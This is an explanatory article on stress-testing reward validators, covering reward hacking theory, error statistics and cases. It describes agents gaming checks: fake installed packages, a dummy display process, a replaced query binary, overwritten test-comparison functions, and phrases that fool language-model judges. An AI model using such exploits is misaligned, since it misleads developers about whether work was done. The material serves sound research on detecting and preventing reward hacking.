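# Stress-testing reward validators with many different optimised policies

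## Reward validators and how policies exploit them

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, a reward validator scores what it did, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The validator can be a short program, a learned model, or a language model acting as judge, and many papers call it a "verifier" or "grader". Developers use validators both to train agents and to rank them on benchmarks, and in either case a high score should mean that the agent did the task. Stress-testing a validator means using many different agents to look for behaviour that scores well without doing the task, before anyone relies on the validator.

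An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose what to do. For a language-model agent, the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Validator reward is the score the validator gives, while true reward is the score a perfect judge of the designer's wishes would give. An exploit is a way of earning validator reward without doing the intended task.

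An early and often-cited example comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. People play it to finish the race, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It circled there, catching fire and ramming other boats, and scored about 20 percent more than human players without finishing the course. Google DeepMind (2020) later explained the target points as a shaping reward, a reward for intermediate steps, that had changed the optimal policy. Training had not failed, because circling earned more points than racing, and a better optimiser would have gained nothing by leaving the lagoon.

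Designers can seldom reward the true goal directly. A true measure of success often gives a reward of 1 at the end and 0 everywhere else, which leaves an agent little to learn from. Booth, Knox and colleagues describe how experts replace it with denser rewards designed by ad hoc trial and error. For much of what language models now do, the more basic problem is that exact judgement costs too much or that nobody knows how to automate it.

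### What a validator takes in and gives out

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) define the validator as a function V that takes a query x and a model's output y and returns a reward r = V(x, y). They also define V*, a hypothetical validator that is always right. The validator reward is the average of V over a policy's outputs, and the true reward is the average of V* over the same outputs. For an agent that works on a computer, y may be the final state of the machine rather than text. The reward is often 0 or 1, though some validators give partial credit.

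An answer checker pulls the final answer out of a response, puts it into a standard form and compares it with an answer key. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports a mathematics checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) found that the open-source checker math-verify accepted all ten responses that mentioned the right number somewhere in the prose but never stated it as a final answer. Ray calls this a mismatch with a stricter rule, and whether it is a fault depends on what the designer asked for.

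A unit-test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones, so it cannot catch errors that appear only on other inputs. One attacker in Gupta and Joshi's survey targeted a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software. On 28.5 percent of them, it found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. A single attempt was enough on 18.4 percent of the tasks.

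To build a learned reward model, developers show people pairs of responses and ask them to pick the better one. They then fit a model that gives each response a score, so that the difference between two scores predicts which response people would pick. The model learns from the features that went along with being picked, rather than from quality itself. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) names length, an authoritative tone and formatting among the surface features that a policy can then inflate.

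With a language-model judge, the developer gives a general-purpose model the question, the response and sometimes a reference answer, and asks it to judge the response. Some judges approve a response containing only a colon. In another case from Gupta and Joshi's survey, a policy was trained against a judge that wrongly rewarded phrases used to introduce reasoning, and it came to include the words "Thought Process:" in 94 percent of its outputs.

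The four types of validator do not all err in the same direction. Answer checkers err mostly by rejecting correct work in an unexpected format, while test suites and judges err more often by accepting bad work. However, Gupta and Joshi warn against inferring too much from a validator's type, because what the validator checks and who built it matter more.

### How a searcher raises its score

A searcher is anything that looks for high-scoring behaviour, and its optimiser is the algorithm it uses to raise its score. Three optimisers are common in this field.

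Best-of-n sampling draws n responses without changing the policy, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. If a share p of the policy's responses contain an exploit, the chance that at least one of n draws contains it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. An exploit that appears in one of every hundred responses on average has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in ten draws and a 63 percent chance in a hundred.

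Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates, which may be policies, programs or plain texts. It drops those with low scores, makes altered copies of the rest, scores the copies and repeats.

Policy-gradient training changes a policy's weights to make rewarded behaviour more probable. A common version for language models, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several responses to one prompt and calculates an "advantage" for each by subtracting the group's mean reward from the response's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If the validator accepts one response in a group of four, that response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and the others get about −0.58 each. Training then makes the accepted response more probable and the others less probable. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group's rewards don't change the policy.

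None of the three needs to see how the validator works inside. Repeated scores are enough.

A searcher's results also depend on its hyperparameters and seed. Hyperparameters are the choices a developer makes before a run, such as the size of each training step, the number of responses in a group, or the strength of the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point. That penalty directly affects optimisation pressure, which is how far a searcher has moved from its starting behaviour in pursuit of a higher score. The seed fixes the random choices in a run, including which responses the policy samples. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a policy trained against a language-model judge collapsed under five of ten seeds, mostly into empty outputs that the judge accepted.

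### False positives, false negatives and what optimisation does to them

Ray defines the errors precisely using two functions of a completion c, which is a response or a finished attempt at a task. A(c) is 1 if the validator accepts c and 0 otherwise. T(c) is 1 if c is truly correct and 0 otherwise.

- A false positive is a completion with A(c) = 1 and T(c) = 0, wrong behaviour that the validator accepts.
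- A false negative has A(c) = 0 and T(c) = 1, correct behaviour that the validator rejects.

The false-positive rate is the share of wrong completions that the validator accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct ones that it rejects. A false positive is a single event, while an exploit is a method the policy can use to produce any number of them. T also depends on what the designer wants. If the designer wants sound reasoning as well as a right answer, then accepting a right answer reached by bad reasoning is a false positive.

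Some errors do fairly little harm. Suppose that the validator errs at random, with a false-positive rate ρ⁺ and a false-negative rate ρ⁻ that stay the same whatever the policy does. A wrong completion then earns ρ⁺ on average and a correct one earns 1 − ρ⁻. Correct work keeps a lead of

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

GRPO compares responses only with one another, so the policy learns from this lead. With a 20 percent error rate in each direction, J is 0.6, so the signal is weaker but still in the right direction. Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, though they can also lower the final accuracy when the training budget is fixed.

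A real validator's mistakes usually depend on some property of the completion, which a policy can learn to produce or avoid. When a validator wrongly rejects correct answers in one format, correct answers in other formats still earn reward, so the policy shifts towards those formats. Many false negatives therefore disappear during training. False positives become more common, because the policy is rewarded for any wrongly accepted answers it can reach and learns to produce more of them.

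Egashira and colleagues saw both happen. They trained two small models on sums of decimal numbers, where a program can compute T exactly, and introduced faults into the validator one at a time. When the validator rejected correct answers in a common mathematical format, the models stopped using that format and ended up close to where they would have been with a faultless validator. When it accepted near misses, the false-positive rate rose to almost 1 by about step 50. After that, nearly every response earned reward, so the models had little to learn from and true reward stalled.

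The worst result came from a validator that accepted any output containing the word "python". The models learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented result, and accuracy fell to 0.6 percent, against 85.6 percent with a faultless validator. When the keyword was "Certainly" instead, accuracy was about 64 percent, since a model can say "Certainly" and then do the sum properly. The GRPO arithmetic above explains the collapse. Once exploits earn the top rewards in each group, honest attempts that fail get a negative advantage, and the policy unlearns the behaviour that would have improved it. The planted faults are cruder than most natural ones. Even so, complete collapse could follow from a false-positive rate that was very low at the start, so an error rate measured only once, before training, may not be a reliable guide.

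The effect does not depend on large models or elaborate training. Ray ran a simple evolutionary search over ready-made answer templates against a deliberately faulty mathematics checker. The search ended with an average validator reward of 0.967, but correctness was 0.154 when measured by a stricter checker that stood in for T. When Ray ran the same search against the stricter checker, it reached 0.762 on both measures. Ray wrote the faults and supplied the templates, so the experiment demonstrates the mechanism but does not show how common such faults are in practice.

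### One task, three exploits

SETA is a collection of more than 4,500 tasks for training agents that work by typing commands into a terminal (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Language-model agents generate each task, which includes an instruction, an isolated software environment, a reference solution and a test suite. The test suite is the validator, and the reward is the share of tests that pass, plus a bonus of 0.2 if all of them do.

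Each suite must pass two automatic checks. No test may pass if the environment is untouched, and every test must pass after the reference solution runs. These checks cover only an untouched environment and one good solution, not anything else an agent might try, so Shen and colleagues are too generous when they take the second result as confirmation that the validator is correct. A language-model judge also audits the tasks that every trial attempt failed, which led the team to discard 94 of them, about 2 percent, as badly designed. This audit catches tests that demand something the instruction never mentioned, but it misses tasks with an easy exploit, because many attempts at those tasks pass and the judge never reviews them.

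In SETA task 1219, the agent must prepare a server for browser tests that take screenshots at three resolutions. It has to install and configure a driver for a virtual display, a screen that exists only in software, so that the standard query program reports all three sizes. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit in which agents passed the validator in three ways without setting up the display. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) published the attack records from that audit.

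In one exploit, the agent created packages that had the names of the required software but nothing useful inside, and the system's package manager listed them as installed. In another, it used a dummy process that looked like the running display server, together with marker files that made the start-up appear to have worked. In the last, it replaced the query program's binary with one that just printed the three expected resolutions.

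These exploits achieve the same result by deceiving different parts of the system: the record of installed software, the list of running programs and the tool that reports on the display. A developer who found the fake binary might add a test that the query program is genuine. Zhong and colleagues use this repair as their example and state that it leaves the other exploits open. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from an overlapping team, more cautiously says that a defence against one route "may leave the others open". That caution seems right, because a test that took a real screenshot at each resolution might stop all three exploits at once. But a developer who had seen only one exploit would have little reason to write that test.

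Repairing one exploit can also lead attackers to others they had not needed before. Zeng and colleagues followed one coding task, a bug fix in the astronomy library Astropy, through a series of attacks and repairs. The attacker first substituted its own tests for the real ones. After a repair prevented that, the attacker disabled the function that compared results. The next repair added a separate comparison function, which the attacker overwrote. Later attacks fabricated answers, skipped tests or ended the run early. A stronger model then failed in all three attempts to exploit the final validator, but succeeded in all three against a version that had received a single repair, based on attacks collected beforehand. The sequence shows that a validator can have further exploits after the first is repaired, but three attempts on one task are weak evidence of how much repeated repair helps in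 general.

A developer who finds one exploit, blocks it and sees the same agent fail has therefore learned more about that agent than about the validator. It is unclear how varied the searchers must be before their failure to find anything new counts as evidence. Ten seeds of one policy might have found all three exploits in task 1219, or they might have found the fake binary ten times. The searchers that a developer can run beforehand are also often weaker than the policies the validator will eventually face, so the exploits they find are useful only to the extent that they predict what the stronger policies will do.

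## What one clean training run shows

Suppose a developer trains one policy against a validator and finds no exploit in the policy's behaviour. To judge the validator, the developer also needs to know how it scores behaviour the run never produced, and how likely another run is to produce that behaviour.

### Soundness depends on the set of policies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, built this dependence into their definition. Write V(π) for the average validator reward of a policy π in some environment, and T(π) for its average true reward. The two rewards are hackable relative to a set of policies if the set contains a pair π and π′ for which

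V(π′) > V(π) and T(π′) < T(π).

Two policies π and π′ form a reversal if moving from π to π′ raises the score but makes the behaviour worse. If a set of policies contains no such pair, the rewards are unhackable on that set. Ties do not count as reversals.

Three policies are enough to show how much the set matters.

| Policy | Validator reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
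| C | 3 | 0 |

A developer who starts from A and trains until the policy becomes B sees both the validator reward and the true reward double. The validator is unhackable on the set {A, B}, and further measurements of those two policies will never reveal a problem. Adding C to the set makes the same validator hackable, because C has the highest validator reward and the lowest true reward. Training with a different seed, or continuing the same run for longer, might produce C.

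In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room has a true value of 1. If the designer rewards only the attic and the bedroom, the robot may leave the kitchen dirty, but the reward is unhackable because no choice of rooms scores higher than another while having a lower true value. If the designer rewards only the attic, the reward is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and has a true value of 1, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 and has a true value of 2. Leaving rooms out of the reward is safe here only if their combined true value is no greater than that of any single rewarded room, and few designers could check that kind of condition for a real task.

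The main theorem concerns large sets of policies, such as the set of all stochastic policies, meaning every way of assigning probabilities to actions. On that set, a validator is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. Skalse and colleagues describe a policy by its visit counts, the expected number of times it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Average reward is the sum of each visit count multiplied by the reward for that state and action, so every policy is a point in space and every reward function is an arrow showing which way reward increases. If the two arrows point in different directions, some small step raises one reward and lowers the other. Where the set has room for a step in any direction, the policies at both ends of that step are in the set and form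 a hackable pair.

Skalse and colleagues show that it does not help to consider only good policies, on the grounds that training should not end at bad ones. The set of all policies within a fixed margin of the best score still contains policies that can be changed slightly in any direction without leaving the set. The same is true of the set of nearly deterministic policies.

Finite sets are different because there are gaps between their policies. For any true reward and almost any finite set, Skalse and colleagues prove that some imperfect but useful validator never reverses a pair. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a detail of this result by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. This rules out sets of two, where a validator can only rank the policies correctly, reverse them or tie them, and none of these is both imperfect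 and useful. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable validator exists, and the validator in the table above is hackable on a set of just three policies.

A guarantee for a small set of policies can therefore be correct but cover very little. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired reward is unhackable relative to a set containing only the optimal policy for that reward and a reference policy. This guarantee covers a training run that reaches the optimum, but not one that stops somewhere else.

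Skalse and colleagues state most of the limits of these results. The mathematics covers finite environments in which reward depends on the current state and action. A real network can represent only some of the possible policies, and the theory for infinite sets of that kind is incomplete. Their definition of hackability counts tiny reversals as well as disastrous ones. It also counts excellent behaviour that scores badly, which training against the validator is unlikely to find. They write that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking". For an imperfect validator and a rich set of policies, at least one reversal almost certainly exists. A developer needs to know how likely training is to reach one.

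### The chance of missing an exploit

Let p be the probability that a training run under a fixed recipe finds a given exploit. If the runs are independent, the probability that all n of them miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The same formula applies to best-of-n sampling, but here each draw is a whole run, even if that run produces a million responses, because a policy that has settled into doing the task honestly keeps doing so.

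If one training run in ten finds an exploit, a single run has a 90 percent chance of missing it. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing the exploit at least once, the developer needs at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) runs, where p is the probability that a single run finds it. That is 29 runs if one run in ten finds the exploit, and 299 if one in a hundred does.

After n clean runs, a developer can also use the formula to find the largest p that would still produce n misses 5 percent of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). When n is large, this is close to 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is about 3.

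| Clean runs | Chance of missing an exploit with p = 0.1 | 95% upper bound on p | 3/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | no use |
| 5 | 59% | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 35% | 26% | 30% |
| 29 | 4.7% | 9.8% | 10.3% |
| 100 | under 0.01% | 3.0% | 3.0% |

The first row matters most. At the usual level of confidence, a single clean run cannot rule out an exploit that nine runs in ten would find. This problem arises in practice. In Gupta and Joshi's case of the language-model judge, five of ten seeds collapsed, so a developer who had trained one policy against that judge would have had about an even chance of seeing nothing wrong.

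Research papers often use more than one training run, but not many more. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a study of how faulty validators affect training, reports averages and standard deviations over five seeds. Five seeds can give a fair idea of what usually happens, but they are more likely than not to miss something that happens in one run out of ten.

Even these numbers are optimistic, because they hold only if someone would recognise the exploit on seeing it, the developer fixed the number of runs beforehand, and the runs' outcomes are independent. The value of p is also specific to the training recipe. A larger model or a longer run has its own p, and the clean runs give no direct information about it.

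### A sound reward or a weak optimiser

In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) examined the usual way of testing a learned reward, which is to train a policy on it and then look at what the policy does. They call this the rollout method. If the policy behaves badly, the reward may be wrong, or the reward may be right and the optimiser may have failed to raise it. The result looks the same in both cases, so repeating the run cannot by itself show which one occurred.

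Good behaviour from a trained policy is also ambiguous. The reward may be sound, or it may give a high score to terrible behaviour that the optimiser was too weak to find. In the second case, a hundred runs with different seeds would still produce only well-behaved policies, because they would all use the same weak optimiser.

A bad reward can go undetected even when the optimiser succeeds. Gleave and colleagues imagine a user who prefers state X to Y and Y to Z, and a learned reward that ranks them X, Z, Y. The trained agent correctly goes to X. If X later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to Z, the worst of the three. The reward always ranked Y and Z in the wrong order, but this didn't affect the agent's choice during the test because X was available.

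Gleave and colleagues found that two learned rewards looked good because of the policies used to judge them. The task was to move a point round a wall in a maze to reach a goal. They tried two versions of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which uses demonstrations of the task to learn a reward and train a policy at the same time. The resulting policies had true returns of −5.43 and −5.05, about as good as the −5.19 of policies trained on the true reward. The researchers then trained new policies from scratch on the two learned rewards, with nine seeds for each, and average true returns fell to −27.3 and −30.7. The rewards had been adequate for the narrow range of behaviour that the original policies went through, but a new policy starts outside that range.

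Another of their rewards, Mirage, shows that training can reveal a difference that other comparisons miss. Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gives more reward than the goal does. A random policy seldom reaches the spot and an expert has no reason to go there, so comparisons based on either policy's behaviour placed Mirage close to the true reward. Policies trained on Mirage averaged −30.4, evidently because the optimiser found the spot. Gleave and colleagues conclude that any black-box test, including the rollout method, is informative only about the transitions it visits.

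Gleave and colleagues proposed comparing two reward functions directly, without training a policy. Their method, EPIC, first removes differences that cannot change which policy is best, such as scale, and then measures how well the two rewards correlate over a chosen collection of transitions. Later work found problems with EPIC. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) accepts the criticism of the rollout method but restricts the comparison to transitions that are roughly possible in the environment. *STARC* (2023) proves that EPIC can assign a positive distance to two rewards that rank all policies identically, and that it fails to limit the loss that usually matters in practice, the share of achievable reward that a policy gives up. A direct comparison also needs a true reward function, which Gleave and colleagues admit is rare outside benchmarks. A developer with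 a test suite or a language-model judge does not have one, so the remaining option is to run searchers against the validator.

### New policies trained on old rewards

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) expanded the maze result into a full study. They call the policy that trains alongside a reward the sampler. A relearner is a new policy trained from scratch after the reward has been frozen. Most earlier work had reported only how well the sampler did. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues had trained new policies on frozen rewards for Atari games, but they discussed this in only about half a page.

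McKinney and colleagues fitted their reward models to comparisons in repeated rounds. In each round, a program with access to the true reward compared pairs of short clips of the sampler's behaviour, and the sampler then trained on the updated reward. If two clips had total true rewards R₁ and R₂, the program picked the first with probability e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂), so its choices were usually right when the difference was large but nearly random when it was small. Because they knew the true reward, McKinney and colleagues could score every policy exactly.

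The larger experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose true reward is forward speed minus a penalty for effort. McKinney and colleagues varied the sampler's training budget, the total number of steps it trained for, with settings that included 1 million and 8 million. Every reward-learning run had 50 rounds and 2,000 comparisons, regardless of the budget. For each budget, they carried out ten reward-learning runs, froze the ten rewards and trained five relearners on each, using the same algorithm and settings as for the sampler. Each budget therefore had 50 relearners but only ten independent rewards.

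Samplers with larger budgets earned higher true returns, but relearners trained on the resulting rewards earned lower ones. A developer who chose a reward by the sampler's returns would therefore have preferred the budgets that produced the worst rewards for training other policies.

McKinney and colleagues offer a hypothesis based on the training data, though the experiment did not test it separately. A sampler with a large budget soon runs well, so nearly all the clips show good running. The reward network learns to separate good running from slightly better running but gets few examples of the progress from flailing to running, where every relearner has to start. The small-budget clips covered the whole range.

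Low true return has two possible causes here. A relearner may have found an exploit in the frozen reward, or the frozen reward may have given a relearner starting from scratch too little guidance to learn to score well on either the frozen or the true reward. The proposed explanation fits the second cause at least as well as the first. HalfCheetah therefore shows that a good sampler does not guarantee a good reward, but it is weaker evidence that the rewards contained exploits.

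In a smaller experiment, McKinney and colleagues used a grid of 20 by 20 cells, divided by a wall with a narrow gap, where the agent earned reward for staying in the inside half. They calculated each relearner as a near-optimal policy for the frozen reward instead of training it, so a weak optimiser could not be to blame for failures. Over 20 seeds, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, and some ended with a true return near zero. The samplers had mostly stayed inside, so the data contained little about the outside half. The reward networks sometimes produced unjustified high rewards there, and thoroughly optimising those rewards led the agent outside.

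McKinney and colleagues removed the problem by training five reward networks on resampled versions of the data, putting them on a common scale and using their mean. The networks' errors outside the data differed, so averaging lowered the falsely high rewards, and every relearner now did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers performed about the same with one network as with five, so testing only the original policy would not have revealed that averaging made the reward safe to reuse.

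The budget effect did not appear in every grid. In one with a single rewarded corner, training the sampler more did not noticeably harm relearners, although the learned reward ended up further from the true one, as measured by EPIC. McKinney and colleagues also note that all their true rewards were simple and that remedies which work at this scale may not work at a larger one.

The study's details are now mainly of historical interest. Its relearners started with random weights, whereas a developer training a language-model agent starts with a model that can already do much of the task, so missing guidance for beginners is probably a smaller problem. But the practice the study criticised has a modern equivalent, in which a team adjusts a judge or test suite until one model trains well against it, then uses the same validator for the next model.

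### Flawed validators that passed

A clean run is hardest to interpret when nobody knows whether the validator has a flaw. Two recent projects used validators with known flaws, and in both, ordinary training mostly failed to exploit those flaws.

The research group EleutherAI built djinn, a collection of about 750 coding problems. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes 26 types of exploit, each with its own deliberately exploitable validator, and one secure validator that measured what the code really achieved. Some exploits needed only a particular string in a comment, while others were hard for the best open models of the time. Every problem description contained a hint, disguised as a specification, a log or an error message, from which a model could in principle work out the exploit.

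The team trained models from the Qwen 3 family, mainly those with 8 and 14 billion parameters. They tried single attempts and repeated attempts with feedback, different mixtures of exploits and different hyperparameters. They describe many variations but don't say how many runs they did. Unless the prompt told the models to look for exploits, the models learned to use them very slowly or not at all. In the run that EleutherAI presents, the gap between the exploitable and secure validators' rewards grew about a fifth as fast as the reward itself. The gap includes honest attempts that were buggy but passed weak tests, so it overstates the exploitation.

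The clean runs do not seem to have been due mainly to a lack of ability. In a follow-up, EleutherAI fine-tuned larger models on 371 examples covering 13 types of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35 percent of them. Without being asked, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25 percent, while Qwen exploited less than 5 percent. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen models do not readily carry a habit of exploiting from one problem to the next, which would also explain why they learned slowly in the original runs. If so, the clean runs reflected a tendency of one model family, and a developer who switched to another would lose whatever protection it gave.

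The other project is smaller and its records are more detailed. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to produce an exploiting policy by training Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, to play Wordle. In Wordle, the player guesses a secret word. A green tile marks a correct letter in the correct place, and a yellow tile marks a letter that belongs elsewhere. The true score was higher when the model solved the game in fewer turns. The flawed rewards gave points for coloured tiles, so a policy could in principle score higher on them by collecting tiles than by finishing the game.

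The author made seven attempts with GRPO, with one seed each, and gradually made the flaw easier to exploit. The early attempts rewarded green tiles more than yellow ones, then both equally, then yellow ones more. Later attempts based the reward on the total over a game instead of the average, so longer games earned more. The last one also removed the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point. None of the seven ended with a policy that exploited the flaw. Two of them improved the model's play, and it solved 66.5 and 68.0 percent of games, compared with 57.5 percent at the start.

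The author's explanation starts with how much more the exploit earned than normal play. Under the averaged rewards, the difference was only 0.03 to 0.04, and the starting model, which had already learned from examples of competent play, could raise its score by playing better. Switching to total rewards and favouring yellow tiles increased the exploit's advantage to about 1.2. The starting model already sampled some of the profitable behaviour, since its six-turn games earned about 2.00 and its two-turn games about 1.06.

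In the sixth attempt, the exploit did appear. Between about the 60th and 80th groups of games, the average length rose to the maximum of six turns and the training score rose to 2.750. By the 100th group, the length had fallen to 3.75 turns and the score to 1.731. If those readings are reliable, the policy stopped using a behaviour that scored higher, and the final result was clean because optimisation failed. The readings may be partly noise, because each group contains eight games with the same secret word. Either way, a developer who inspected only the final policy would have missed the exploit. Stopping a run early can also miss an exploit that appears later.

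The seven failures to exploit the reward are weak evidence that it was safe. Even seven clean repeats of one recipe would allow p to be as high as 35 percent, and these were seven recipes with one run each. The author then showed that the flaw was real by training the model to imitate a scripted player that chased yellow tiles before solving the game. The resulting policy scored 0.527 on the averaged reward, against 0.390 for the starting model, while its true score fell from 0.245 to 0.207. The two measures rank the policies in opposite orders, which makes the reward hackable in the sense defined by Skalse and colleagues. The new policy also solved more games than the starting model, though more slowly, so a check of the solve rate would have shown an improvement.

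A single run can also wrongly suggest exploitation. An earlier imitation policy seemed to lower the true score by 0.051, and the author certified it as exploiting. Two repeats of the same recipe, measured on a fixed list of secret words, changed the score by −0.002 and +0.002, so the author withdrew the claim.

In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, small models learned to exploit a planted fault within about 50 steps. The difference probably lies in how often the starting policy happens to produce the exploit and how much more reward it then gets. A model doing arithmetic often produces near misses, and each one the validator accepts gets the full reward. GRPO cannot reinforce an exploit that never appears in a group, and it has little basis for favouring one that scores barely higher than a legitimate solution.

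### The case for a single run

Unlike most other tests, a single full training run uses the real model, optimiser, tasks and training length, so nobody has to argue that the result carries over. An attacker told to cheat, by contrast, may find exploits that ordinary training would never reach, and a developer who fixes all of them may spend effort on pairs of policies that matter only in theory.

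Real training also finds exploits that designers do not think of. *Gaia2* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for language-model agents, describes reinforcement learning with the benchmark's validator as the reward. On search tasks, where success requires only one write action, the agent learned to fill that action with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the language-model judge and led it to accept wrong answers. After the developers added a general style check, further training runs no longer produced the exploit. They also test the validator on altered copies of correct solutions, which is sensible, but those copies are unlikely to include code like this.

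A single confirmed exploit is enough to prove a validator faulty, so even one real training run is well worth doing, although a clean result proves little.

The other argument is cost. A team may be able to afford 29 training runs for a half-billion-parameter model that plays Wordle, but even a second run may be too expensive for a frontier model, and its developers would ignore advice to do 29.

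The defence is strongest when the trained policy is the product. McKinney and colleagues concede that someone who needs only a policy that works passably in the training environment can keep the sampler and discard the reward. The developer can then test that policy directly, and exploits that other policies might have found no longer matter. But developers seldom discard a working validator. They reuse it for the next model or publish it as a benchmark, and each new training run against it may find exploits that the first run missed.

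## Varying seeds, hyperparameters and optimisers

The simplest way to vary training runs is to change only the seed. This draws another run from the same distribution, so it can change which exploit a run ends on, but an exploit that the recipe almost never finds stays just as rare. A language model gives almost any text some probability, but a run has to sample an exploit often enough to learn it. Changing the temperature, the length of training, the optimiser or the starting model changes the distribution itself, and can make that happen in a run within the developer's budget.

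### How much reward an exploit needs

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, estimated how often is enough. They define an exploit's exposure as the number of times per training step that the starting policy would earn reward from it:

exposure = N × s × f.

Here N is the number of responses per step, s is the share of the starting policy's responses that use the exploit, and f is the share of those exploiting responses that the validator accepts. With 256 responses per step, an exploit that appears in 1 percent of responses and passes three times out of four has an exposure of 1.92.

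Lyu and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on mathematics problems against seven language-model judges. Most of the judges had known weaknesses, such as accepting a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. The original model produced one of the 14 patterns they tracked in only 19 of 174,760 responses, and in three control runs it found no exploit within 300 steps. The researchers then briefly fine-tuned the model on data that included the patterns, each at 0.3, 1.2 or 4 percent of the examples, and trained it against the judges again. On hard problems, an exploit took hold in 12 of 21 runs. In all 12, the pattern with the highest exposure took hold first. The pattern the judge accepted most often came first in only six runs, and the pattern the policy produced most often in only two.

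These patterns were rewarded between 234 and 804 times before they took hold, so the number of steps this took was roughly inversely proportional to exposure. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold within 300 steps. At the original model's natural rate, even a judge that accepted every instance would give fewer than 0.03 rewards per step, so a few hundred rewards would take about 10,000 steps. Ten seeds of 300 steps each would almost certainly miss the same flaw in the judge.

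The choice of tasks matters too. On easy problems no pattern took hold, even with an exposure as high as 9.4. In a group of eight responses, GRPO gives each accepted one an advantage of √(7(1 − q)/(8q)), where q is the share that the judge accepts. The vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of responses on hard problems and about two-thirds on easy ones, so an accepted exploit had about 2.6 times the advantage on hard problems. A developer who tests a validator on tasks that the policy already does well may therefore see no exploit take hold, even if the validator is vulnerable. The easy and hard problems came from different sources, though, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap.

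### Seeds

When an exploit is common from the start, the seed hardly matters. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* reports GRPO runs with five seeds, all of which moved in the same direction. On average, the validator's acceptance rate rose from 69.5 to 99.4 percent while correctness fell from 30.5 to 2.2 percent. Exploits already made up 56 percent of accepted responses before training, so every run had many exploits to reinforce. In Gupta and Joshi's case, by contrast, the policy collapsed under five of ten seeds, so the outcome depended on chance.

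Seeds probably disagree most when an exploit's exposure is close to the level it needs to take hold before the run ends. The runs by Lyu and colleagues fit this: one of their judges was exploited under only one of three seeds, which was also the only seed where any pattern's exposure passed 1.92. But the runs do not isolate the effect of chance, because each seed also had a different assignment of planting rates, so the three runs started from different policies.

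A fixed seed does not guarantee that a training run will repeat exactly. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), which reproduces a method for preventing reward hacking, notes that the software libraries it uses can give different results from the same seed. A developer who finds an exploit should therefore save the policy and its transcripts, because rerunning the seed may not reproduce the exploit.

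### The Q*bert bug

An older case shows how much can depend on a single run. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) trained networks to play Atari games with a simple evolution strategy. In each round, the strategy added random noise to the network's weights to make 798 variants, tested each on the game, and moved the weights towards a weighted average of the best 50.

In Q*bert, the player hops between platforms to complete a level. One trained policy finished the first level and then jumped about seemingly at random. For reasons the researchers could not explain, the game did not advance to the next level. Instead, the platforms blinked and the score climbed to almost a million. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) gives the previous best score as around 24,000 and says the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not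 know of the bug.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues ran this setting three times. The final policies averaged about 263,000, 16,700 and 5,100 points, so one run in three found the bug. With so few runs, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true share of runs that find it is about 1 to 91 percent. Three runs of OpenAI's evolution strategy averaged between 4,300 and 12,775 points and evidently missed the bug.

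Even the successful policy triggered the bug in only 8 of 30 evaluation games, so a developer who watched one game would have had a 73 percent chance of missing it. Training length also mattered. About a fifth of the way through training, none of the three runs averaged more than 8,000 points.

The same algorithm also produced a different exploit in Q*bert. The agent lured an enemy into following it off the edge, lost a life but earned enough points to regain it, and repeated this instead of finishing the level.

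### Four searchers with the same budget

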